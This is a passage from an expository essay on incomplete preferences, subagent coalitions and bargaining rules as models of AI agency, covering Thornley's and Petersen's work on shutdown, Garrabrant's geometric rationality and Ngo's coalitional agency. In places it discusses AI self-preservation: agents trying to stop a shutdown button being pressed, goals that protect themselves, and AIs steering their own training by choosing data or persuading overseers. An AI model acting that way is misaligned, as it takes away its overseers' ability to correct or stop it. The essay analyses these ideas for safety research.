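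Thornley's essay argues more broadly against the common claim that mathematical theorems imply that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. The theorem behind the four conditions on preferences assumes completeness and doesn't mention dominated strategies. The complete class theorem, which is also often cited, does concern dominated strategies, but it too assumes complete preferences. So do Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three conditions. One commenter replied with a theorem that an agent nobody can money-pump has no cycles in its preferences. Thornley accepted the theorem, but it doesn't rule out preference gaps.

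### Petersen's rule and what it guarantees

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) extends plan comparison to decisions of any length. In the discussion of the essay, Petersen traces the loss in Wentworth and Lorell's argument to two assumptions: their agent looks only one step ahead, and it keeps what it already has unless offered something it prefers.

Petersen's replacement, Dynamic Strong Maximality, builds on a rule from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). The agent lists the plans still open to it and removes every plan that is worse than another. It then removes any plan that it considers exactly as good as one it has already removed, and repeats this until there are none left to remove. Petersen adds that, among the remaining plans, the agent avoids any that is worse than a plan it could have followed earlier. This condition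 only narrows a set of plans that are already acceptable, so it never requires the agent to act against a preference.

Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain. If the agent knows what choices it will face, the proof requires only that no cycle in its preferences includes a strict preference. The agent can then reach exactly those outcomes that no other available outcome beats.

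Under uncertainty, the proof also assumes that the agent's preferences between plans stay the same over time, that it values a plan by averaging over what might happen, and that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The last assumption isn't needed if the agent works backwards from its final choices.

The theorem refutes the claim that an agent with preference gaps must follow a dominated strategy. A real system may still not follow the rule, which requires foresight and a memory of what the agent has passed up. Wentworth and Lorell's argument about training still applies to a short-sighted agent, which lacks that foresight.

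Risk also creates a problem that better planning doesn't remove. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proposes that an agent should prefer one gamble to another only if it prefers some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. The paper proves that, over a rich enough range of options, an agent with preference gaps cannot satisfy both this principle and independence.

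The market of Alice and Bob shows how the conflict arises. If they judge by expected gains, both prefer an even gamble between their two offers to no trade. But a market in which each has a veto would not prefer either result of the gamble to no trade, since each result leaves one of them $1 poorer. The paper keeps the principle and gives up independence. Petersen's rule instead averages each utility function over the possible outcomes, so an agent using it prefers such gambles.

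### Whether past choices close the gaps

Each option the agent passes up can limit what it accepts later. After enough choices, it might behave just like an agent that never had preference gaps, an effect Petersen calls trammelling. Petersen argues that this does not happen when the agent can foresee its choices, and gives the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but the mule was free to choose either when it set off, and choosing the hay did not reduce that freedom.

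Trammelling can occur when the agent doesn't foresee an option. Suppose it chooses mushroom pizza over pepperoni with a coupon, believing that this is its last choice. Someone then offers to swap the mushroom pizza for plain pepperoni. The agent has no preference between mushroom and plain pepperoni, but plain pepperoni is worse than the pepperoni with a coupon that it turned down, so it will reliably refuse the swap, as if it preferred mushroom.

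Petersen proves limits on how far trammelling can go. It does not occur if the agent discovers only new routes to options it already knew about. If new options do appear, the limit depends on sorting all the options into groups, so that the agent can compare any two options in the same group but no two from different groups. The agent can then always choose among the best options of the different groups, however many choices it has made. It cannot have passed up anything better than the best option in a group, so its past choices never rule that option out. For example, if the groups are pepperoni pizzas and mushroom pizzas, each with coupons of various values, the agent can always choose between the best pepperoni offer and the best mushroom offer.

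Many ordinary preferences can't be sorted into groups where each option is comparable with everything in its own group and nothing outside it. As a pair, John and David can compare anchovy with sausage, and sausage with pepperoni, but not anchovy with pepperoni. Anchovy and pepperoni would both have to be in sausage's group, which would wrongly make them comparable with each other. Petersen's other guarantee doesn't need groups, but it covers only options to which no other option is preferred, and John and David prefer sausage to both anchovy and pepperoni. Thornley's proposal fits these limits better, because its AI has no preference between being shut down at one time and at another, however good or bad the outcomes are. Petersen leaves open what happens when unforeseen options and chance events occur together.

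Where a gap does close, the way it closes depends on the agent's history. Suppose one copy of an agent chooses plain mushroom over pepperoni plus a coupon, and later refuses to swap it for plain pepperoni. A second copy does the same with the toppings reversed. Someone who saw only the refusals would conclude that the copies had opposite goals. If an agent's goal is whatever ranking predicts its choices, each copy's goal depends on its history.

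On Petersen's account, the copies still have the same preferences, and their pasts only restrict what they will accept. An agent choosing between pepperoni with a coupon, plain pepperoni and plain mushroom will never take plain pepperoni. A utility function that ties pepperoni with a coupon and plain mushroom predicts this correctly. But if mushroom with a coupon becomes available, the function predicts that the agent will always choose it over pepperoni with a coupon, whereas an agent with a gap may choose either. So closing one gap doesn't give the agent a utility function.

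### Wentworth's replies

Wentworth objected that Petersen's rule "just frontloads all the trammelling". The agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. Wentworth argued that, for shutdown, the agent's behaviour matters more than which other plans it would have found acceptable.

Part of this objection follows from Critch and Russell's result that a policy on the Pareto frontier maximises a fixed weighted sum of utilities. An observer watching an agent carry out such a policy cannot distinguish the agent from an expected utility maximiser. Petersen replies in the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that the agent might choose differently if it faced the same options again. And while several plans remain acceptable, the agent has no reason to make one more likely than another, which is the attitude to shutdown that Thornley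 wants.

Another commenter applied the sweetening pump to shutdown. Suppose that nobody presses the shutdown button in outcomes A and A-minus, that somebody does in outcome B, and that the only route from A-minus to A goes through a press. An agent that refuses this route misses a sure gain, while one that takes it influences whether somebody presses the button, as a group of bargaining subagents would. Petersen answered that the rule lets the agent end up with either A or B and requires neither. That is true, but the rule forbids keeping A-minus, so an agent that never misses a sure gain cannot always leave the button alone.

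Petersen accepts that the rule alone does not make an AI safe to shut down, and notes that Thornley's proposal adds further requirements. The theorems also concern a single agent with preference gaps. If a designer built such an agent out of real subagents, Petersen expects that collusion between them would be the major initial hurdle. Wentworth's *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* asks whether the gaps that show up in an agent's behaviour are immune to trammelling, and leaves open whether Petersen's rule makes them so.

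Wentworth also questioned whether decision trees, the branching diagrams of choices that Thornley and Petersen both use, are a good model of an agent's environment. Using a small tree means assuming that most other trades have no chance of being offered. Wentworth expects the counterexamples to the contract argument to matter much less in a world with many more opportunities to trade. Petersen replied that the theorems hold for trees of any size and complexity, as long as some tree represents the agent's situation faithfully. Petersen added that if an agent is wrong about its situation, its mistakes come from its false beliefs, not its preference gaps.

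This answers the logical objection but leaves a practical one. Thirty yes-or-no offers allow more than a billion sequences of answers. An agent with a utility function may have just as many to consider, but unlike an agent with preference gaps, it doesn't need to remember what it has turned down. If memory and planning take substantial resources, filling the gaps could be a more efficient way to avoid losses.

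Recent work examines whether preference gaps are worth having in an AI. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon's *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which an AI assists a human. Each act includes an instruction about whether to shut down, and preferences about the rest of the act must not depend on preferences about that instruction.

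Thorstad (2026) is more critical in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. He restates Thornley's theorem that, under six assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses it. He argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" by making models perform worse. Petersen's theorem does not rule out this loss of performance, since an agent can avoid every dominated plan and still be less useful than one without preference gaps.

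### When the subagents have gaps too

So far each subagent has had complete preferences, and the gaps have come from disagreements between subagents. A subagent could also have gaps of its own. For example, two subagents might be dividing a unit of computing time and a unit of memory, each unsure how to weigh one resource against the other. Suppose each subagent scores its share of each resource at 10 times the square root of that share, then takes a weighted average of the two scores. It considers every weighting that gives computing time between a third and two thirds of the weight, and it prefers one bundle to another only if that bundle scores at least as high on all of these weightings and higher on some.

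Danan, Gajdos and Tallon's extension of Harsanyi's theorem covers cases like this by giving the whole a set of weighted sums instead of one. The whole then has preference gaps even if the subagents' relative weights are fixed. Suppose the subagents count equally. If they split both resources evenly, their utilities add up to 14.1, however each subagent weighs the resources. If subagent 1 gets 80% of the computing time and 20% of the memory, the total is anywhere from 11.9 to 14.9, depending on how each subagent weighs them. The whole cannot rank these two splits because the second total can be higher or lower than the first.

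One might hope for a general method that turns any such group of subagents into one expected utility maximiser. Danan (2022), in *Partial Utilitarianism*, proves that no method can do this if it meets three modest conditions:

- the whole is indifferent between two options whenever every subagent is indifferent between them on all its utility functions;
- its ranking of two options depends only on the subagents' utilities for those two;
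- it is not always indifferent between everything.

The proof takes any two options and widens each subagent's uncertainty until the options look the same from both sides. A complete ranking must then treat them as tied. Independence implies that the tie remains when the uncertainty returns to its original size, so the whole agent would be indifferent between every pair of options. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon found that picking one utility function for each subagent makes a single weighted sum possible for one particular group, but a general method that does this breaks the second condition.

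Danan also describes a whole that gives up independence instead of completeness. It can judge each option by its least favourable weighted sum. In the example, it would choose the even split, since 14.1 is more than 11.9. Such a whole has complete preferences but does not maximise expected utility.

Gaps inside the subagents also make the Pareto frontier much larger. If the subagents had no gaps and weighted the two resources equally, a split would be on the frontier only if it gave subagent 1 the same share of both. These splits form a line through the square of all possible splits. With the gaps, about 74% of the square is on the frontier. If the subagents divide the computing time evenly, any division of the memory that gives subagent 1 between 6% and 94% is on the frontier. Most trades that would have benefited both subagents now leave at least one worse off under some weighting, so it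 no longer prefers the trade.

Mandler (2016), in *Distributive justice for behavioral welfare economics*, restates a 2014 result showing that this problem is general. When people's preferences have gaps, the set of Pareto-optimal allocations can have the same dimension as the set of all allocations, and sometimes every allocation is optimal. The result requires that, at some optimum, the rates at which people are willing to exchange goods overlap by some margin. Small changes to the allocation then leave an overlap, so every nearby allocation is also optimal.

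A bargaining rule such as Nash's cannot narrow this down by itself, because it needs one utility function for each subagent. Suppose neither subagent gets anything if they fail to agree. If both give the resources equal weight, the Nash solution splits each resource evenly. If subagent 1 puts two thirds of the weight on computing time and subagent 2 puts a third, subagent 1 gets 80% of the computing time and 20% of the memory. If the weightings are reversed, subagent 1 gets 20% of the computing time and 80% of the memory. All three solutions are consistent with the subagents' preferences, so someone has to fill the gaps before the rule can pick one.

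Mandler finds that adding up utilities one resource at a time can still give a unique answer. This works when the value of each resource doesn't depend on how much a subagent has of the other, and each additional portion is worth less than the one before. In the example, counting both subagents' gains equally leads to an even split of each resource, however anyone weighs computing time against memory. But this method requires judging which subagent gains more from an extra portion, and subagents with no common unit of utility have no agreed way to do that.

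## The view that a fair compromise is not a utility function

Thornley and Petersen's agent gives up completeness, which means it has no preference between some of its options. In 2022 Scott Garrabrant, who studies the mathematics of agency, proposed a coalition that can rank any two options but sometimes violates independence. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI, drew on this idea to argue that a well-run coalition of subagents need not become an expected utility maximiser. Both start from fairness, because subagents that agree to share may want to keep sharing after they merge, and a weighted sum of their utilities does not always let them.

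### Multiplying expected utilities

Garrabrant calls his rule geometric rationality. To score a lottery, the coalition calculates each subagent's expected utility, raises it to a power that represents the subagent's share of influence, and multiplies the results. The powers add up to 1, so the score is a weighted geometric mean. A coalition with one member is an ordinary expected utility maximiser. If there are two members with equal influence, and utilities are measured from the disagreement point, the highest-scoring option is the Nash solution.

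Like the Nash solution, this rule needs no common unit of utility. The coalition still needs a zero point for each subagent and a set of powers, and the subagents' preferences don't determine either. Garrabrant also sees the product as reconciling two ideas of fairness, maximising average utility and maximising the utility of whoever is worst off. If we rescale the utilities so that every subagent gets 1 from the chosen option, no other option has a power-weighted average above 1. So no option can give everyone more than 1, and the chosen option is best by both standards.

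Suppose the coalition must give one indivisible good to one of two equally powerful subagents, and the good is worth 1 to whoever gets it. Giving it to either subagent scores √(1 × 0) = 0. Flipping a coin gives each an expected utility of ½ and scores √(½ × ½) = ½, so the coalition prefers the coin flip to both of its possible results. An expected utility maximiser never does this, because it values a lottery at the average of its values for the prizes, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it.

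The preference for the coin flip breaks independence. The axiom requires that A is at least as good as B exactly when "C with probability p, otherwise A" is at least as good as "C with probability p, otherwise B", for any C and any p below 1. Here, giving the good to subagent 1 ties with giving it to subagent 2. Mixing an even chance of "subagent 1 gets it" into both options leaves the first unchanged and turns the second into the coin flip, so by independence they should still tie.

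The example is much older than Garrabrant's work. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* credits it to Diamond (1967) and Machina (1989), where a parent or social planner flips the coin. The paper also shows that even very weak requirements of fairness in people's chances conflict with independence. Harsanyi's theorem does not rule out such a coalition, because it assumes that the whole maximises expected utility.

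### A married couple and a job in California

Garrabrant's example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, deciding where to live for the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, but Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston if these were the only options. However, Bob has an 80% chance of a job offer in California. He would like living there far more than in either city, and Alice would like it about as much as Boston. They will take the job if the offer comes, and they have to decide where to go if it doesn't.

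Garrabrant gives no numbers, so the utilities here are illustrative. California is worth 10 to Bob and 2 to Alice, and they have equal power.

| Plan | Bob expects | Alice expects | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Boston | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 8.2 | 2.2 | 18.0 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 8.6 | 2 | 17.2 |

With no chance of a job in California, Boston is better than Atlanta. If there is an 80% chance of one, Atlanta becomes the better fallback, because Bob already expects to gain so much from California that the couple can favour Alice if it falls through. This reversal violates independence, under which adding the same chance of California to both cities should not change their order.

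The reversal depends on how likely the offer was. With these utilities, Atlanta is the better fallback if the chance of an offer is above one third, and Boston is better if it is below. So when the couple move, their choice between the two cities depends on the probability of an offer that they know did not come. One critic objected to this mixing of beliefs and preferences.

It also seems to make the couple exploitable. Suppose they choose Atlanta as the fallback, and the offer doesn't come. If they compare the two cities afresh, they prefer Boston, so an outsider can charge them a penny to switch. They end up with "California if possible, otherwise Boston", minus a penny if the offer doesn't come. Both would prefer the same plan without the fee, which they could have chosen at the start.

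Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, argues that ex-ante prioritarianism prescribes sequences of choices that lower everyone's expected well-being. This view in ethics adjusts each person's expected well-being to give priority to the worse off, then adds up the results. Garrabrant's rule has the same form, since the logarithm of a weighted product is a weighted sum of logarithms.

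Garrabrant replies that the couple would refuse to pay the penny, because Bob had his chance of California and Atlanta was part of the deal that gave him that chance. The couple are "updateless", meaning that they carry out the plan they judged best in advance, even after learning which possibilities did not come about. If they never discussed a fallback, they can still work out what they would have agreed to and do that. *On The Independence Axiom* likewise argues that dropping independence makes an agent neither irrational nor exploitable. That is true of the couple only as long as they keep to their plan. Petersen's rule similarly requires an agent with preference gaps to remember what it has turned down.

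Another critic pointed out that Bob still wants to live in Boston, and that insurance could leave both of them better off than Atlanta would, because they could move to Boston and Bob could more than compensate Alice. Garrabrant agreed that a couple who can transfer utility at a fixed rate should maximise the sum at that rate and compensate each other afterwards. He had chosen a major life decision because compensation is difficult there. Compensation might be much easier for subagents that divide computing time, and his argument would then apply less often to them than to married couples.

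The critic who objected to mixing beliefs and preferences also argued that the couple don't have to violate independence. Their utility function could depend on facts as well as places, so that "Atlanta, after an offer was possible" and "Atlanta, with no job in prospect" count as separate outcomes. Wentworth's traveller, who ranked New York and Boston differently depending on the city they came from, stopped looking inconsistent for the same reason. The couple could, for example, follow Bob's utilities if the offer comes and Alice's if it doesn't. They would then choose California with an offer and Atlanta without one, maximising expected utility throughout.

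This removes the contradiction, but the couple can write the function only after they have struck the bargain. If the chance of an offer had been 20%, they would have wanted Boston as the fallback and needed a different function. Also, if outcomes count as distinct whenever their histories differ, almost any behaviour maximises some utility function, so calling the couple a maximiser does very little to predict what they will do.

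### Saving the world or playing video games

Garrabrant thinks that it makes sense for one person to treat conflicting desires in the same way. In his example, one part of a person wants to save the world and has two thirds of the power, while another part wants to play video games and has one third. The person could turn out to be in any of five worlds, numbered 1 to 5, and time spent on saving the world does five times as much good in world 5 as in world 1. If pᵢ is the share of time that goes to saving the world in world i, then, leaving out constants that don't affect the choice, the two utilities are:

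S = p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅ for the world-saving part, and

V = 5 − (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅) for the video-game part.

With powers of two thirds and one third, the person maximises the cube root of S²V, which is equivalent to maximising S²V.

| Plan | S | V | S²V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of the time on saving in every world | 10 | 1.67 | 167 |
| All time on saving in worlds 4 and 5 only | 9 | 3 | 243 |
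| All time on saving in worlds 3, 4 and 5 only | 12 | 2 | 288 |
| All time on saving in worlds 2 to 5 only | 14 | 1 | 196 |
| All time on saving in every world | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The best plan is to spend all the time in worlds 3, 4 and 5 on saving the world and all the time in worlds 1 and 2 on video games. Each part gets 20% more utility from this plan than from spending two thirds of the time in every world on saving it. The world-saving part gives up the worlds where it could do little good, and the video-game part gets more playing time overall.

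Garrabrant then argues that this model gets the video-game part wrong. Someone who wants to save the world may care equally about every world they could be in, but someone who wants to play video games usually wants to play in the world they are actually in. A person who turns out to be in world 5 never gets to play, and extra games in world 1 do not make up for that. So he divides the video-game part into five, one for each world, and gives each a power of 1/15.

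The person now maximises S¹⁰(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅). The same plan also maximises the product of ten copies of S and the five numbers 10(1 − p₁), 20(1 − p₂), 30(1 − p₃), 40(1 − p₄) and 50(1 − p₅). These fifteen numbers add up to 150 under any plan, so their product is largest when each is 10. The shares of time for saving the world are then 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5, and S falls from 12 to 10.

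In both models, video games have one third of the power. The plan changed because Garrabrant replaced one subagent that cares about the total with five that each care about one world. The five still accommodate each other to some extent. The person spends four fifths of the time in world 5 on saving the world, but would spend two thirds if world 5 were the only possibility.

Garrabrant uses similar reasoning to defend a betting rule called the Kelly criterion. Suppose someone with $100 can bet at even odds on a coin that they think has a 60% chance of landing heads. One part of the person controls $60 and bets it on heads, and the other controls $40 and bets it on tails. The opposing bets cancel, which leaves $20 on heads, the amount the Kelly criterion recommends. A person who maximised expected dollars would bet everything every time and almost certainly go broke. But this example does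 not require breaking independence, since an expected utility maximiser whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth would place the same bets.

Garrabrant thinks that fairness isn't needed within some groups of goals, and that the agent should add up utilities there as usual instead of using the product. If every small preference had its own protected share, the agent would spread its effort in proportion to its preferences and never really maximise anything. So someone has to decide which preferences count as separate subagents, and the video-game example shows that this decision can change what the agent does.

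### Goals that protect themselves

Garrabrant's work significantly influenced Ngo's *Coalitional agency* (2024). Ngo had previously argued that as an AI becomes more intelligent, its goals become more systematic, until it maximises a single simple quantity of no value to people. *Coalitional agency* describes an opposing pressure. An agent has a reason to protect its current goals, because a future self with different goals would not go back to them.

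An agent can't simply freeze its goals, because its concepts change as it learns. Ngo gives the example of a medieval believer whose highest goal is to get their soul into heaven, and who then realises that there are no souls and no heaven. They could drop the goal or adapt it, perhaps into avoiding torture while alive. To keep it unchanged, they would have to base every decision on increasingly convoluted hypotheticals in which God exists.

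Ngo models the trade-off between preserving goals and systematising them with three assumptions, and has doubts about each.

- **Goals behave like subagents that understand their situation.** They look after their own interests, including their own survival. Ngo calls this even more speculative than attributing such understanding to a whole AI. He finds it plausible for large subagents, such as ones that correspond to a broad worldview, and less plausible the smaller the subagent is.
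- **The agent also has a goal of making its goals more systematic, and bargaining between this goal and the others shapes how they change.** The objection is that gradient descent may change an AI's goals without its consent. Ngo answers that AIs could come to influence their own training by choosing or creating the data, by controlling how they explore or think during training, or by persuading the people in charge.
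- **Outside incentives do not dominate the agent's behaviour, but they affect each goal's bargaining position and how easily the goals can make binding agreements.** Here Ngo's doubt is about what would make an agreement binding when a smarter later self wants to break it.

If the assumptions hold, Ngo expects the way goals develop to be "highly sensitive to initial conditions". A simple subagent that gains some influence early can keep it after other subagents become far more intelligent, much as an adult still gives weight to childhood goals. Two AIs with the same goals could then develop differently because those goals gained influence in a different order. The single-minded maximiser is the special case in which the goal of systematising has unlimited bargaining power.

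Ngo also suggests that safety measures could change the internal balance even if the AI can get around them. A subagent that shares human goals could warn people about the others, and this possibility might give it influence even if it never issues a warning. Ngo describes all this as speculative and vague. He identifies what might affect the final goals but gives no equation for how much influence an early subagent would keep.

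### One cake and two maximisers

In 2025 Ngo made the case against weighted sums with a simpler example. Alice and Bob are expected utility maximisers who each value cake in direct proportion to how much they get, and they want to merge into one agent. If Alice gets a share x of the cake and Bob gets the rest, a weighted sum of their utilities is w₁x + w₂(1 − x). An agent that maximises this sum gives the whole cake to whoever has the larger weight. If the weights are equal, every division has the same total, so the merged agent is indifferent and the smallest incentive could lead it to give one of them everything.

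The difficulty arises because the utilities in the cake example are linear. In the resource-split example, each extra portion is worth less than the one before, so equal weights lead to an equal split. Maximising the product of the two utilities, x(1 − x), also splits the cake equally, but that product is not a weighted sum of the utilities.

An older example replaces the cake with the universe. One AI gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips, another gets 1 if at least 60% becomes staples, and otherwise each gets 0. An agent that maximised the equally weighted sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal was slightly more likely to succeed. If the AIs already knew which goal that was, the AI with the other goal would never agree to the merger. Both might accept a coin flip to decide the new agent's goal, but no expected utility maximiser strictly prefers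 the flip to both of its results.

One reply to the cake example is that Ngo's Alice and Bob do not think like agents with linear utilities. Such an agent would take an even chance of slightly more than two cakes over one cake for certain. Suppose a bag of flour makes two cakes for one of them and only one for the other, and each is equally likely to be the one who gets two. Each expects three quarters of a cake if they split the flour equally, but a whole cake if all of it goes to the person who can get two cakes from it. An agent that weights their utilities equally would follow the second policy, and both of them prefer it before they know which of them would get the flour.

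A more general reply uses the Pareto frontier. If a merger left Alice and Bob below the frontier, they would choose a better one. By Critch and Russell's result, a merger on the frontier maximises some weighted sum of their utilities, provided that they have the same beliefs. Where the frontier is curved, Alice and Bob can merge directly into a maximiser with the corresponding weights. Where it is flat, they can first flip a coin to decide which maximiser to become. On this view, they become an expected utility maximiser in either case, and bargaining determines only which one.

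The reply applies to Garrabrant's couple too. If Alice's utility counts four times as much as Bob's, California scores 18, Atlanta 13 and Boston 11. A maximiser with these weights would choose California if possible and Atlanta otherwise, as the couple do. But if no job were in prospect, the couple would choose Boston, and a maximiser would do the same only if Alice's weight were less than twice Bob's. So a single set of weights can reproduce any one bargain, but not also the bargains the couple would have made in other circumstances.

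The weights are even less informative in the model with five video-game parts. The powers imply a weight of 1 on S and a weight of i on playing games in world i. With those weights, every plan has a weighted sum of 15, including never playing. Garrabrant's plan maximises the sum, but so does every other plan, so the sum cannot explain why the person would choose his.

### Bargaining over procedures

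Ngo accepts that the Pareto argument holds for idealised mergers but doubts that real coalitions can carry them out. Critch and Russell assume that the parties choose one policy for everything the agent might observe, that the agent remembers everything, and that each party knows the other's beliefs at the start. They call the last assumption critical. Real subagents can't list every situation in advance, so they can't bargain over what to do in each one. A merger based on a weighted sum also gives them reasons to misreport their preferences and break promises.

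Ngo illustrates the limits of merging with a marriage in which each spouse is responsible for some decisions. When they can't consult each other, their decisions will sometimes clash, and the result falls below the Pareto frontier. One spouse could reach the frontier by deciding everything and giving the other's interests their proper weight. The other would probably refuse, having no assurance that the fair weighting would continue, so the couple keeps divided control and accepts some waste. Ngo therefore considers only mergers that the parties can build by consulting the existing agents, and thinks these need a standard of rationality other than Pareto optimality.

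A commenter suggested that two AIs could jointly build a successor and check its code as they went. Ngo replied that this solves the problem only if the code contains explicit utility functions that the AIs can combine. With a neural network that nobody can interpret, it isn't clear what to combine.

In Ngo's proposal, subagents bargain over how to make decisions rather than over outcomes. In "I cut, you choose", for example, one person divides the cake and the other picks a piece. The person who cuts does best by making the pieces equally good in their own eyes, and nobody has to report a utility function. Ngo suggests a different kind of procedure for each part of an agent's thinking.

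Ngo suggests using markets for predictions. Each subagent bets where it thinks the others are wrong, so subagents can specialise, and they profit from correcting inconsistencies. Plans need a different mechanism, because a subagent can profit from predicting one detail of a plan but must control all the details at once to carry it out. Ngo therefore suggests auctions, in which subagents bid for the right to carry out a plan and receive its reward. A subagent that considered only that reward would never bid more than it expected to receive, but a commenter noted that a subagent might overbid to mislead its rivals.

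No later result can show which subagent's values were right, so Ngo proposes voting on values. The rule he discusses selects the option on one randomly drawn ballot. Suppose two subagents have one vote each, and each values its own favourite at 1, the other's favourite at 0 and a compromise at 0.7. If both vote for their favourites, each expects 0.5. If both vote for the compromise, each gets 0.7, so they have a reason to make a deal. But if only one votes for the compromise, it expects 0.35 and the other expects 0.85. Ngo adds that bargaining under this rule rewards subagents for starting from extreme positions.

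An agent run by such procedures may have no single utility function. Ngo suggests treating the market's prices as the agent's beliefs and the result of the vote as its goals. He hypothesises that idealised bargaining over procedures would often converge on something like this combination. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), which Ngo co-wrote, also combines subagents by a weighted product, but it multiplies probabilities instead of utilities.

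Ngo supports the hypothesis by citing Critch's work on agents that settle disagreements by betting influence on their predictions. The robot that gives the cake to whoever predicted its colour behaves like a betting market. But Critch and Russell also prove that the robot's policy is optimal for a single decision problem, in which a weighted coin decides in advance whether Alice's or Bob's picture of the world is true, and the robot maximises expected utility without seeing the coin. So the result supports the idea that merged agents will settle bets, but it gives no reason to think they will stop maximising expected utility.

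A critic suggested that any such coalition is unstable, because the subagents could pick a leader at random and become an ordinary maximiser. Ngo answered that this is very far from the Pareto frontier. This holds in the resource-split example, where a random leader who took everything would give each subagent an expected utility of 5, against 7.07 from an equal split. In the cake example, each subagent does equally well with a random leader or an equal split. Even in the resource-split example, a maximiser that weighted the subagents' utilities equally would choose the equal split, so the subagents can avoid a random leader without giving up a utility function.

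The stronger reason for keeping a coalition is that subagents may think in different concepts. One subagent might produce a clever, convoluted plan, and another might find no flaw in the plan on its own terms but know from experience that such plans tend to fail. Ngo compares forcing both into one set of concepts to merging political factions, where the new party usually neglects something that one of the old ones cared about. He agrees that the difference disappears as planning approaches perfection. The chess program Stockfish, for example, can ignore the usual rules of thumb because it calculates so many moves ahead. Ngo expects AI to plan that well in the real world only when it is well beyond what he would call superintelligence.

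## How the disagreement point and the bargaining rule fix the result

Whether subagents merge into one maximiser or remain a coalition, a bargain determines how much each of them counts. The result depends on their preferences, the disagreement point and the bargaining rule. When people bargain, the disagreement point is often clear. For example, a seller who cannot agree on a price keeps the goods. It is much less clear what one part of an agent keeps when it cannot agree with another part.

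### What subagents get without a deal

Philosophers have met this difficulty in work on moral uncertainty. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, consider someone who is unsure which of several moral theories is true, and treat the theories as parties bargaining over what that person should do. Their rule has the same form as Garrabrant's, with each theory's power equal to the person's credence in it. They suggest several disagreement points:

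- Each theory gets its worst outcome, meaning the lowest utility that any available option would give it.
- A lottery picks one theory as a "random dictator", with a probability equal to the person's credence in it, and the person does what that theory likes best.
- The person falls back on an outside default, such as doing nothing or doing whatever is best apart from morality.

Even the exact definition of "worst" can change the result. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, a grant-maker divides its credence between a theory on which all sentient creatures count and one on which only humans do. Cash transfers to poor communities score (10, 10) on the two theories, leaflets promoting veganism (20, 0), and a campaign against a disease that harms both people and animals (15, 9). A fourth application, to inject rats with randomly chosen chemicals for migraine research, scores (−50,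 0). Suppose the grant-maker has equal credence in both theories. If only the first three applications exist, the worst outcomes are (10, 0), and the disease campaign wins with a product of 5 × 9 = 45. If the fourth is included, the worst outcomes are (−50, 0), and cash transfers win with 60 × 10 = 600 against the disease campaign's 65 × 9 = 585. The fourth application changes the winner even though nobody would fund it, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give as a reason to take the worst outcomes only from options on the Pareto frontier.

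They call the talk of theories bargaining "only metaphorical" and doubt that there is any fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree. This doesn't undermine their project, because they want a theory of how a person should decide and can pick whichever disagreement point leads to sensible advice. Someone trying to predict what an AI will end up pursuing has to use the disagreement point that the AI's subagents actually face.

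Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, encounters a similar problem with agents too far apart to communicate. Each reasons that similar agents elsewhere will probably choose as it does, so they may all settle on a compromise without negotiating. Treutlein finds it unclear what "no compromise" means here. A natural candidate is that every agent pursues only its own goals.

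The worst-outcome point is the least plausible of the candidates as a description of an AI. If two subagents want opposite things, nothing the AI does could give both their worst outcome. Inaction is at least possible, since an AI can stop working on a task. But it isn't neutral between subagents, because one that wants the AI to switch itself off would get what it wants if bargaining broke down.

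Existing habits are a better candidate for the disagreement point. John and David's vetoes played this role in the pizza example, where any contract had to beat what the pair would have done without one. A trained AI also has observable behaviour before its subagents strike any deal.

Different situations may also activate different subagents, with the active one making the decision. This is a random dictatorship, and an observer could estimate each subagent's probability of deciding by counting how often it is active. Suppose two subagents are dividing a unit of computing time, with utilities 10√x and 10√(1−x) as before. Without a deal, the active subagent takes everything, and subagent 1 is active 80% of the time. The disagreement point is then their expected utilities, (8, 2), and the Nash solution gives subagent 1 a share of 0.82. If the rule also gives subagent 1 four fifths of the bargaining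 power, its share rises to 0.90, because its influence now counts in both the disagreement point and the bargaining rule. With the same bargaining powers and a disagreement point of (0, 0), its share would be 0.80.

An AI's subagents could have a real disagreement point, but it would be hard to recover once they had agreed. In a discussion of bargaining rules, one commenter proposed using whatever really happens when talks break down, then pointed out that nobody learns the outcome of a conflict that the parties avoid. The commenter suggested assuming that agreement sometimes fails and looking at those cases. For an AI, this would mean studying it before its goals are unified, or in situations that its subagents haven't yet made deals about.

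### Four rules applied to one division

Suppose training has left subagent 1 with a habit of using a quarter of the computing time, and the rest sits idle if the two subagents disagree. Without a deal, subagent 1 gets 10√0.25 = 5, half of its best result, and subagent 2 gets nothing. The disagreement point is (5, 0). Four common rules treat it as follows:

- The Nash solution maximises the product of the gains, (u₁ − 5)u₂.
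- The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each subagent the same fraction of the most it could gain. Subagent 1 could gain at most 5. Subagent 2 could gain at most √75, or about 8.66, since beyond that subagent 1 would do better without a deal. The rule therefore sets (u₁ − 5)/5 equal to u₂/8.66.
- The equal-gains rule sets u₁ − 5 equal to u₂.
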